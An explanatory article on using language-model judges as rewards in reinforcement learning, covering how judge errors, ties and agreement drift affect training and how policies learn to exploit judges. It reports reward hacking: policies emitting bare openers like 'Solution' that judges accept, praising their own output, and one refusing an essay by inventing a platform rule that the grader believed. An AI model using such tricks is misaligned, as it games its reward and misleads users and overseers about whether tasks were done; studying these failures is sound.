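### Judges with the same accuracy and different errors

The formula describes learning on a single task, so high average discrimination doesn't guarantee that the agent learns every task. A hypothetical judge might be perfect on nine tasks and accept every attempt at the tenth. Its average discrimination would be 0.9, but the agent would learn nothing from the tenth task. If the judge instead reversed every verdict there, the agent would get worse at that task while improving at the others.

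How errors are spread within a group of attempts at the same problem also matters. Besides using model judges, Plesner and colleagues corrupted 10% of the real test results in different ways. When they flipped the results of individual attempts at random, the best score on new problems averaged 0.864. When they flipped the results of all eight attempts at a problem together, it averaged 0.891, close to the 0.900 without corruption. Flipping whole groups reverses one update in ten, whereas flipping individual attempts corrupts at least one result in 57% of groups. The result for individual flips comes from only two training runs.

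Errors can also remove the comparison between attempts in a group by giving them all the same reward. Two judges with equal error rates can therefore affect training differently, depending on whether their errors reverse the comparisons within a group, randomize them or remove them.

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the model returned to a problem. A real judge is more likely to repeat its mistake, as the phone judges did when several methods accepted the same wrong parking lot. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a single-author preprint on small coding models, studies repeated mistakes. One group of models earned rewards for passing the original tests of 250 Python tasks. These tests, about three per task, accept certain wrong programs every time. The other group had to pass about a hundred different tests per task.

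After 400 updates, the models trained on the weak tests were 0.2 points behind on new tasks, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.4 points ahead to 0.7 points behind. The gap was this small even though about half of the false passes in the main experiment rewarded code that was really wrong. Zhang doesn't claim that this would hold for longer training or larger models, and cites work by Egashira and colleagues (2026) in which systematic false passes on arithmetic problems led to results ranging from a plateau to collapse. None of these findings shows what happens if the error rates rise during training.

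### When every attempt gets the same score

A judge can be accurate and still give an agent little to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this with two statistics. The tie rate is the share of pairs of attempts within a group that receive the same reward, averaged over groups. Group uniformity is the share of groups in which every attempt receives the same reward.

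In one example, eight attempts get rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The six equal rewards form 15 tied pairs out of 28, a tie rate of 53.6%. Because the rewards aren't all equal, GRPO still trains the agent to avoid the worst two attempts, but it provides no signal about which of the other six is best.

Even a perfect judge that answers only "pass" or "fail" can produce many uniform groups, in which every attempt gets the same score. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, all eight attempts succeed in 43% of groups. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are uniform. A judge that flipped a coin would also produce uniform groups less than 1% of the time, so having few uniform groups is useful only if the differences between scores reflect real differences in quality.

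Zhang and colleagues trained two small language models to answer medical and scientific questions. The models gave single text answers, so the results may not carry over to agents. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it met. In one version the judge answered true or false for each criterion, and in another it gave a rating from 0 to 10. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the trained models.

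Ratings reduced the tie rate in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, and reduced group uniformity in seven. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings led to better scores in seven of eight comparisons, even though the judge's measured accuracy was lower with ratings in all four settings. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings led to better scores in only three of eight. Ratings seem to help mainly when the judge can use the finer scale sensibly.

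The drop in accuracy is hard to interpret because the two versions use different measures. A true-or-false answer gets full credit or none, while a rating one point away from the reference counts as 90% right. The references also came from three stronger language models instead of people. Most of the gains were small. With GPT-OSS-20B, the largest gain was from 0.557 to 0.589, and the others were all below 0.02.

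Other results from the same study show that fewer ties don't always lead to a better model. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true-or-false answers without explanations, 38.8% of one model's medical groups were uniform early in training and gave the model nothing to learn from. When the judge explained its reasoning first, 6.2% were uniform. The model's final scores on the two medical tests were still almost the same, at 0.262 and 0.323 without explanations and 0.261 and 0.321 with them.

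## What agreement shows as training proceeds

Most of the agreement rates described so far come from one fixed set of runs, but an agent in training produces different runs after every update. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked their judge once, as is common. They trained Qwen3-4B to find and call software tools, and used the much larger Qwen3-235B as the judge. It assessed whether each answer completed the task (quality), whether the tool results supported the answer's claims (faithfulness), and whether those results contained enough evidence for the task (utility). On 100 "gold" runs, the judge matched human labels 89% of the time on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility. Yue and colleagues conclude that the judge provides a reliable reward.

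The reward combines the three answers, so it can be less reliable than any one of them. A run earns the full 1.5 points only if all three answers are "yes", and one wrong "no" lowers the reward to 0.5 or 0. If the judge's errors were independent, all three answers would be right in about 60% of runs. The published figures are consistent with anything from 53% to 81%, depending on how often the errors coincide. Some wrong answers don't change the reward, because several combinations of answers earn the same number of points.

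The agent produced about 262,000 runs over 128 updates. The 100 labelled trajectories don't show whether the judge was equally accurate on early runs, when the agent still made crude mistakes, and on late ones, when it had learned which answers earn the reward.

Some studies cover more of the training. *InfoMem* (2026) trains agents to answer questions about long texts. An annotator labelled answers from the model before training and from two trained versions, and agreed with the judge on 99.5% of them. If the three sets were equally large, agreement was at least 98.5% on each, so it can't have changed much between them. But the judge and the annotator could both see the correct answers, which makes the task much easier than judging a run without a reference.

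*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used a judge to track how harmful a model's responses became during training. To check the judge, three researchers rated 150 responses from 11 models without knowing the training step. The judge ranked the responses about as well as a person did, with an average rank correlation of 0.831 compared with 0.822 for a human rater, but it seemed to underrate the harm in two of the three environments. The researchers therefore trust it to measure changes in harm during training, but not absolute levels. Measuring changes this way requires the judge to be equally lenient throughout training. If it became more lenient towards later responses, its scores would show a fall in harm that had not happened, and a correlation across all steps might not reveal the error.

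### A judge that passed its test before training

A test before training can leave out the runs that training starts with. This happened in a pilot experiment by Yu, whose draft on learning from comparisons also supplied the LunarLander results described earlier. In a variant called LunarLeft, the spacecraft has to finish on the left half of the landing pad. The simulator's own reward doesn't include this requirement. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite received the requirement in plain words and, every 20 steps, ranked written descriptions of how each run continued. These rankings were the only training signal.

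Before training, Yu gave the judge pairs in which one craft landed on the left and the other on the right, and it chose the left landing in 98% of them. Yu then trained five policies from scratch, and all five crashed in every episode.

An untrained policy almost always crashes, so nearly every early comparison is between two crashes. To improve, the policy has to get credit for crashing more gently. The descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge could not tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. The judge had passed its test on pairs of landings, which these policies never produced.

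Yu added the missing details and trained five new policies. The table compares them with ten policies trained on comparisons from the true objective, also made every 20 steps.

| Source of the comparisons | Landed | Crashed | Ended on the left, if not crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, first descriptions | 0% | 100% | – |
| Judge, fuller descriptions | 27% | 30% | 99% |
| True objective | 92% | 2% | 80% |

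All five new policies learned the stated requirement, but they landed far less often than policies trained on true labels. The new policies ran out of time in 43% of their episodes. Their landing rates varied so much that the 95% confidence interval extends from below zero to 59%.

During this training, the judge agreed with the true comparisons 60% to 69% of the time. Yu links the low landing rate to crashes that were nearly equally bad. When the true scores of two crashes differed by less than 5 points, the judge was right 53% of the time, little better than guessing, and the fuller descriptions made no difference. When the scores differed by at least 20 points, the fuller descriptions raised its accuracy from 74% to 78%.

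The four-point difference in agreement seems too small to explain why some policies learned to land and others never did. If the judge's errors had been random flips, the signal's strength would have risen only from 48% to 56%. The errors with the first descriptions were therefore probably systematic, perhaps because a judge with no information about speed consistently favoured something else. Two judges with nearly the same agreement rate may then train very different agents, although a pilot with five policies per judge is weak evidence for this.

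The low landing rate may have another cause. Many of the craft in episodes that ran out of time may have been standing on the ground with their engines firing slightly, as in Yu's earlier test. The judge's instructions did not distinguish this from a landing. If they were, judging crashes more accurately would not have turned those episodes into landings.

LunarLeft also shows how an agreement rate can change while the judge stays equally good at each kind of comparison. In an invented example, a judge correctly judges 98% of pairs of landings and 65% of pairs of crashes. If 5% of the pairs are landings and the rest are crashes, its agreement rate is 67%. When the policy improves and 60% of the pairs are landings, the rate rises to 85%. Policy-driven drift can therefore raise agreement as well as lower it. Reporting the rate separately for each kind of pair shows whether the judge has changed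 or only the mix of pairs.

### Four checks during one training run

In *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared their judge with a person at several points in training. Their coach is a language model that practises motivational interviewing, which helps people find their own reasons to change their habits. It talks to a simulated client, which is also a model in training.

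A frozen judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each of the coach's replies from 1 to 5 on three qualities: drawing out reasons for change, responding well to reasons against it, and empathy. To each score, the software adds an average of the scores that follow in sampled continuations of the conversation, with later turns counting for less. Two replies form a training pair for DPO if one is at least as high on all three totals and higher on at least one. The client trains on the reverse preferences, so it learns to say things that lead to low scores for the coach.

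A trained practitioner compared 20 pairs of replies from each of rounds 3, 6, 9 and 12 without knowing the round or the judge's choice. The practitioner agreed with the judge on 62 of the 80 pairs. The table gives the results by round, with Wilson intervals calculated from the counts. The last two columns describe the coach and client that held these conversations, which are the versions from the previous round. Long and colleagues tested each separately against a fixed partner.

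| Round | Same choice, out of 20 | 95% interval | Same choice, 10 largest gaps | Coach's score from the judge | Client turns judged emotional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 70–97% | 9 | 2.81 | 14.5% |
| 6 | 16 | 58–92% | 8 | 3.01 | 50.5% |
| 9 | 13 | 43–82% | 7 | 3.40 | 82.5% |
| 12 | 15 | 53–89% | 7 | 4.17 | 50.5% |

Long and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because the coach improved. Early in training, one of the two replies often contains a clear mistake, such as unsolicited advice, and the practitioner and the judge both reject it. Later, both replies are competent and differ only in timing or phrasing, so the choice depends on details that the two may weigh differently.

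Agreement may not have fallen at all. If the true agreement rate had been the same in all four rounds, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. A gap as large as the one between round 3 (the highest) and round 9 (the lowest) would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

If the explanation is right, the judge and the practitioner should also agree more often when the judge sees a large gap between the replies. They agreed on 31 of the 40 pairs with the larger gaps and on 31 of the 40 with the smaller ones. This is a weak test, because Long and colleagues had selected the 20 pairs with the largest gaps in each round, so even the smaller gaps were large. For the same reason, the overall agreement rate of 77.5% describes the judge's strongest preferences. Nobody measured agreement on the other pairs used to train the coach.

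Round 12 fits less well, because agreement was higher than in round 9 even though the judge rated the coach as much better by then. Long and colleagues say the client had changed and was again provoking clear mistakes. They could check this with existing data, since the judge labels the function of every sentence in a reply, including eight kinds of mistake.

The client may also have affected agreement more directly. Agreement was highest in the round where the client was emotional least often and lowest in the round where it was emotional most often. The judge's rubric caps the score for drawing out reasons for change at 2 if the coach tries to do so while the client is upset. If the practitioner applied this cap less strictly than the judge, they would disagree more often about emotional conversations, however good the coach was. Four rounds are too few to establish this effect.

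The judge's preference also takes into account what happened later in the sampled conversations, whereas the practitioner saw only the two replies and the conversation before them. Once the replies are similar, later turns may determine more of the judge's preferences, which would lower agreement even if the judge scored each reply as accurately as before.

A second practitioner would help distinguish these explanations. If the differences had become subtle, the two practitioners should also agree with each other less often in later rounds. If they still agreed on nearly every pair, the cause would more likely be the judge or the later turns it takes into account. The coach's rising score can't distinguish the explanations, because it comes from the same judge and would also rise if the coach had learned to match the judge's preferences without coaching better.

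### Three meanings of convergence

Researchers may say training has "converged" when the reward stops rising, when the judge and people come to agree, or when the policy and the judge come to agree. In the last case, the policy reliably produces what the judge accepts but may still fail to do the task.

A reward can level off even when the model could still improve. In one version of the coaching experiment, Long and colleagues trained the coach but left the client unchanged. The coach's score stayed near 3 from round 5 on, while the coach that trained with a changing client reached 4.25. They argue that the unchanged client had become too easy, so the candidate replies all scored about the same and the coach no longer learned much from the judge's preferences.

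When the reward is a win rate within a group, its average is always zero, so the reward curve can't show whether the policy is improving or crashing every time. A developer has to compare the policy with a fixed opponent or count successes instead.

Agreement between a judge and a reference can grow during training when the judge is trained too. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which, each round, the researchers retrained the reward model on all the preferences collected so far and restarted the policy from the same model. The gap between the reward model's scores and those of the reference, a "gold" reward function, narrowed from round to round.

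A policy and a judge can agree even when the task is not done. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives an example from school mathematics. The policies were small models that wrote single answers, and the frozen judges saw no reference solution. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 69% to 90%, while the share that were correct went from 61% to 59%. The judge must therefore have been wrong about at least 8% of the answers at the start and at least 31% by the end.

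The policy could have learned more from a better reward. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, the same training raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. During training with the same judge, a smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Using the correct answers as the reward gave that policy no detectable improvement either, so its failure to improve can't be attributed entirely to the judge.

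A rising count of audit findings can be misleading in the same way. *PROBE* (2026) trains an auditor that poses as a customer and tries to make a flight-booking agent break its rules. An LLM judge checked for violations of four of the twenty rules. At first, the researchers checked only whether this judge agreed with itself. Two of them later labelled 208 of its cases and agreed with each other almost perfectly (kappa 0.985), but the judge matched their labels in only 39.6% of cases (kappa 0.084).

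One of these rules requires the agent to get explicit confirmation before it changes a booking. During training with GRPO, the number of times the judge flagged a violation of this rule rose from 133 to 302, but a program that checked for the same violation confirmed none of them. The number did not rise like this during training with DPO. The auditor trained with GRPO had learned to produce more of the conversations that the judge misread. The judge had not become worse at recognising this violation, since none of its flags for the rule in the human-labelled sample were correct either.

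To tell the three meanings apart, a developer needs the judge's scores, its agreement with reference labels on current runs, and the true success rate.

| What has happened | Judge's scores | Agreement on current runs | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward has levelled off | Flat | Could be high or low | Could be high or low |
| The judge and people have come to agree | Could move either way | Has risen | Could be high or low |
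| The policy satisfies the judge without doing the task | High | Low | Low |

High agreement doesn't show that the agent has learned the task. A pass-or-fail judge would agree perfectly with a person about a policy that always crashes, because both would mark every run as a failure. Agreement can rise just because the runs have become easier to judge, so the developer should also compare the judge's true- and false-positive rates at each stage of training.

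### Splitting a change between the policy and the judge

To separate drift caused by changes in the policy from drift caused by changes in the judge, let A(s, t) be the agreement rate of judge version s with reference labels on runs from policy version t. Training starts at version 0 and ends at version T. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Runs from the first policy | Runs from the last policy |
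|---|---|---|
| First judge | A(0, 0) = 0.90 | A(0, T) = 0.78 |
| Last judge | A(T, 0) = 0.86 | A(T, T) = 0.80 |

A developer who checks the current judge on current runs sees agreement fall from 0.90 to 0.80, a loss of 10 points. One way to split the loss is to change the policy first and then the judge:

policy's part = A(0, 0) − A(0, T) = 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12

judge's part = A(0, T) − A(T, T) = 0.78 − 0.80 = −0.02.

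By this calculation, the policy caused a loss of 12 points and the new judge recovered 2 of them. The developer could equally well change the judge first:

judge's part = A(0, 0) − A(T, 0) = 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04

policy's part = A(T, 0) − A(T, T) = 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06.

Now the judge seems to have caused 4 points of the loss and the policy 6. Both calculations are correct, and each adds up to a 10-point loss. They differ because the effect of changing the judge depends on which runs it grades. The new judge is 4 points worse than the old one on the early runs and 2 points better on the late ones.

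A judge can change while an agent trains if its developer retrains the judge on recent runs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why retraining can help a reward model that can't represent human preferences exactly. When the policy moves away from the outputs the reward model was trained on, different parameters would fit the new outputs better, even if the original training data had been unlimited. Retraining can find those parameters, but they may fit the early outputs less well.

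Averaging over the two orders gives a single split. In the example, the policy's part is then 9 points and the judge's part is 1 point. These averages are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among its causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses them to divide a change in a model's performance among several shifts in its data. The parts always add up to the total change, and anything that stayed the same gets zero. But the judge's 1 point doesn't show that the new judge is clearly worse on one set of runs and slightly better on the other.

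For most decisions, the developer needs one comparison instead of a split. The developer should compare the two judges on current runs to decide whether to go back to the old judge for further training. The new judge does better on those runs, 0.80 to 0.78. The comparison on early runs, where the old judge does better, 0.90 to 0.86, matters for deciding whether the new judge can regrade an old audit.

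To get all four numbers, the developer has to keep the old judge and some early runs. The reference labels don't depend on the judge, so people need to label only two sets of runs, one from each policy. Both sets should use the same tasks, or a change in the tasks would count as part of the policy's effect.

Small samples limit what such a table can show. With 100 labelled runs from each policy, the first judge's 12-point loss would have a 95% interval of about 2 to 22 points. The two judges would differ by just two correct verdicts on the late runs, 80 against 78.

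Long and colleagues kept their judge fixed, so their four checks all belong in the top row of such a table. But both the coach and the client were training, so the policy's part combines two changes. To separate them, the practitioner would also need to include in the comparison a late coach's replies to an early client and an early coach's replies to a late client.

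## When the judge stays fixed and the agent learns its errors

Policy-driven drift can raise a judge's false-positive rate because the rate depends on which failures the judge grades, and training makes the failures it accepts more common. In the invented parking example from the first section, the judge accepted 10 of 40 failed runs early in training and 45 of 50 later. Its false-positive rate rose from 25% to 90%, although it passed and failed the same kinds of run as before.

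Researchers saw this pattern in reward models before LLM judges became a common source of rewards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described it in 2023 as over-optimisation. In their set-up, which Liu and colleagues later adopted, a "gold-standard" grader stands in for human preferences and is not used to train the policy. As training continues, the policy's scores from the reward model keep rising, but its scores from the gold-standard grader begin to fall.

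### The judge-truth gap

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a single-author preprint, measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The same model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without access to the correct answer. Zhou then paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. A program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but Zhou did not use its results in training. Zhou also switched off the model's reasoning mode and required a short, structured reply. This kept accuracy low, so there were many wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly accept.

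Training raised the share of test answers that the judge accepted from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs. The share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The training pairs help explain this result. On the test questions, about 72% of the answers the judge accepted before training were wrong, as were about 97% of those it rejected. If the training questions were similar, most pairs compared two wrong answers, so the model learned from them which wrong answers the judge would accept but little about which answers are right.

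The pass rate follows the formula given earlier for a judge's reported success rate. Before training, with an accuracy of 20.9%, a true-positive rate of 96.4% and a false-positive rate of 65.1%, it is 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716. Subtracting the accuracy gives what Zhou calls the judge-truth gap:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate).

The first term counts wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers it rejects. Zhou gives separate rates for one training run, in which the true-positive rate stayed at about 96% while the false-positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. The gap therefore grew by 23 points almost entirely because of false passes. However, it was already 51 points before training, so an audit of the untrained model would also have badly overstated its accuracy.

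The gap can't exceed 1 − accuracy, the share of answers that are wrong, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. Zhou presents this bound as falsifiable, but no measurement could violate it. The measurements are more informative because they show how close the gap came to the limit during training.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
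|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning step by step | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | – |

The third row also shows that a small gap doesn't mean the judge is good. When the model reasoned step by step, the judge still accepted more than half of its wrong answers, but the gap was small because only about one answer in six was wrong. On harder questions, the same false-positive rate would produce a much larger gap.

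A developer can exploit a judge's errors without any training by generating several answers and keeping one that the judge accepts. Zhou tried this on 120 programming problems. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote and judged the programs and was allowed to reason at length. With one program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on the real tests, which was 27%. When the judge chose from 16 programs, the gap grew to 59 points, but the chosen programs' pass rate on the tests was only 29%.

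### Testing a frozen copy of the judge

The same model wrote the mathematics answers and judged them, so training might have made the judge more lenient as well as changing the answers. To separate these effects, Zhou kept a copy of the judge from before training and had it grade wrong answers written before and after training. This is the comparison in the top row of the table in the previous section, where the first judge grades the first and last policies.

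On 128 test questions, the frozen judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The number of wrong answers barely changed. Because the judge stayed the same, the increase must come from changes in the answers.

The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that passed before, so the model had not simply learned to pad its work. Zhou describes them as neatly structured but with incorrect arithmetic.

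Another run used the same questions and training method but based the reward on whether the final answer matched the correct one. The gap moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three points. In this comparison, using the judge's verdict as the reward raised the pass rate by 14 points but didn't improve accuracy. DPO alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the inflation.

### Why a panel of judges accepted the same mistakes

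A developer might try to catch these answers with a judge from another company. Zhou took the answers from one training run to all 1,319 test questions and had several other models grade them, none of which had supplied rewards in that run. The shares of right answers in the table are the published discrimination plus the false-positive rate.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Right answers accepted, before → after |
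|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, so the errors the policy learned to exploit were not all specific to Qwen3-4B. The increase was smaller for Llama than for the other judges.

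The last row is for a panel that accepts an answer only if all three judges do. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and averaged 65% over three training runs. The judges were so lenient individually that the panel would have accepted 47% even if their mistakes had been independent. The rest comes from overlap between their mistakes. When Llama, the strictest judge, accepted a wrong answer, the other two both accepted it about 97% of the time, so adding them to the panel caught almost none of the wrong answers Llama accepted.

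The judges' mistakes also overlapped before training. At that point, independent judges would together have accepted about 24% of the wrong answers, but the panel accepted 44%. A developer could measure this overlap on a labelled set before training to estimate how much protection a panel would give.

After training, Qwen3-4B accepted 90.6% of the wrong answers and Gemma, a judge from a different company, accepted 91.8%, so the two judges must have agreed on the wrong verdict for at least 82% of them.

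Zhou explains the overlap with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If an answer looks plausible enough, all the judges accept it, and so does any voting rule in which an extra vote in favour never hurts an answer, including majority and unanimity. The model is a simplification, since the judges' verdicts on wrong answers were only moderately correlated (0.29 to 0.38, where 1 would mean identical verdicts). Judges that looked at different evidence, for example by running a program, could avoid this problem.

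Using the panel as the reward didn't help either. The policy had to find answers that satisfied all three judges at once, and the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Most of these judges could have solved the problems themselves. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them when allowed to reason, but it usually accepted the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, meaning that the displayed answer influences the judge's own view of the solution.

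With the ordinary prompt, the judge accepted 89% of wrong answers on the 128-question test. It still accepted 72% when told to solve the problem before scoring and to reject the answer if it was unsure. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing and could accept the policy's answer only if the two matched, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. A Llama judge given the same procedure accepted 3.5%.

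If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake as the policy. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7%. When the judge was told to solve the problem first, its false-positive rate was 72%, ten times that limit, so those verdicts can't have come from independent solutions. A developer can run the same check on other judges if the task has answers that a program can match.

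The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of anchoring. The ordinary judge had at most 256 tokens to return a record with two scores and an explanation, which left little room to work through a problem. In a related experiment with Gemma, the judge that solved the problem itself had its reasoning mode on and could write up to 2,048 tokens. Matching a stated answer is also a stricter rule than giving a score. Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning or the matching rule.

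The remedy also depends on the judge being able to do the task. On the programming problems, asking the judge to write its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge choosing among 16 programs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap rose from 59 to 64 points.

When the judge used for the training reward solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the inflation but hardly changed the policy's accuracy. The judge and the policy were the same model here, and the policy did badly mainly because it wasn't allowed to reason. A developer who trains a policy at the limit of its abilities may not have a judge that is so much better at the task.

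### Judges that reason at length

Liu and colleagues tested whether judges that write out long reasoning are harder to exploit when there is no correct answer to match. The gold-standard grader, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers. The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict these scores, some directly and some after reasoning. These judges provided the rewards for three small policies, which gave single answers to general instructions, such as requests for essays.

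Judges that scored directly led to reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from their judge, while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. With a larger judge, the gpt-oss-120b ratings peaked higher and declined later. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the decline.

Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters got increasingly high ratings from both their own judge and gpt-oss-120b. The next table compares these outcomes with each judge's earlier agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does but counts nearly equal scores as partial agreement. A value of 100 means perfect agreement.

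| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies, as rated by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, scores directly using a rubric for each task | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasons, never saw gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasons, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Ratings kept rising |
| 8B, reasons, learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Ratings kept rising |

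A developer choosing by agreement would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with a rubric. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than one point in agreement, but the policies trained with them received very different ratings.

However, the high ratings did not reflect real improvement. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same deception in all of them. In one, the user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The policy refused, claiming that a platform rule forbade it to write essays. It then added text to suggest that its reply had ended, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a rule that banned exactly this request. The gold-standard grader treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The grader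 continued to miss the deception even after the researchers rewrote the grading instructions to target it.

The outputs also deceived a grader with a different task. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the same policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8%. It added requirements that its answer already met to the user's request, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine parts of the request. Policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

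The successful reasoning judges had learned from the reasoning of the gold-standard grader, gpt-oss-120b, and may have learned its blind spots too. A policy that deceived such a judge would then also deceive the grader. This would explain why the policies trained with the other judges, which had seen only the grader's scores or rubrics, fooled their own judge but not the grader. This explanation is an inference from the results. Liu and colleagues instead stress the value of access to the grader's reasoning.

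Either way, comparing a judge with a stronger language model can miss reward hacking. The two would agree and the scores would rise, but the user would still have no essay. Checking against correct answers, as in Zhou's experiment, avoids this weakness because persuasive writing can't make a wrong number match the right one.

### Empty answers and self-praise

A policy can sometimes fool a judge with a simple trick. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only openers, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted them even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

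In later tests on GSM8K, this judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted the single word "Solution" for 90.5% of the problems, and GPT-4o accepted it for 40.1%. Yet both agreed closely with people when Zhao and colleagues tested them on 500 ordinary answers, with a kappa of 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o. That comparison did not reveal the weakness because the ordinary answers included nothing like the empty ones the policy learned to write.

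Asking Qwen2.5-72B to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts raised the average rate at which it accepted ten empty answers on GSM8K from 87.6% to 95.5%. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge compared only the policy's answer with the correct one, reduced that rate to zero. Zhao and colleagues also nearly eliminated the problem by training new judges on thousands of openers labelled as wrong. The judges they attacked date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may not accept the same phrases, but training could still lead a policy to others.

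*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a policy trained to simulate the environments in which agents act. Given an agent's command, for example, it predicts what a computer's terminal would display. An LLM judge scored each prediction on five criteria. The policy learned to raise its scores by praising its own work, with remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions did not make the simulation more accurate.

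To counter the policy's self-praise, the Qwen Team used a program to check predictions on some tasks, so praise could not affect that part of the reward. The team also instructed the judge to require an exact match for any content with only one correct value, and showed it only the predicted display, without the policy's reasoning. The team reports stable training with this design but gives no figures for how common the self-praise was or how much each measure reduced it.

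Such errors could spread to other models. An agent trained in a simulated environment that reports success too often may learn that a command works when it would fail on a real computer.

### Training runs in which the gap stayed small

Training against a fixed judge doesn't always inflate its scores. Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, training five times with different random seeds. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points while accuracy stayed about the same. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor the false-positive rate rose. One run without inflation therefore doesn't show that a second run with the same judge would be safe.

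Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, also found no inflation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics for 100 updates, using a judge with about 27 billion parameters to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 should be correct. To calibrate their judge, they asked it about each answer twice, reversing the order of the two options, and averaged the results. They then adjusted the probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models and used the adjusted probability as the reward.

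Throughout training, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy. On 500 new problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% for a policy rewarded using the correct answers. A third policy, given random rewards, reached only 72.8%, so the first policy's improvement probably came from its reward.

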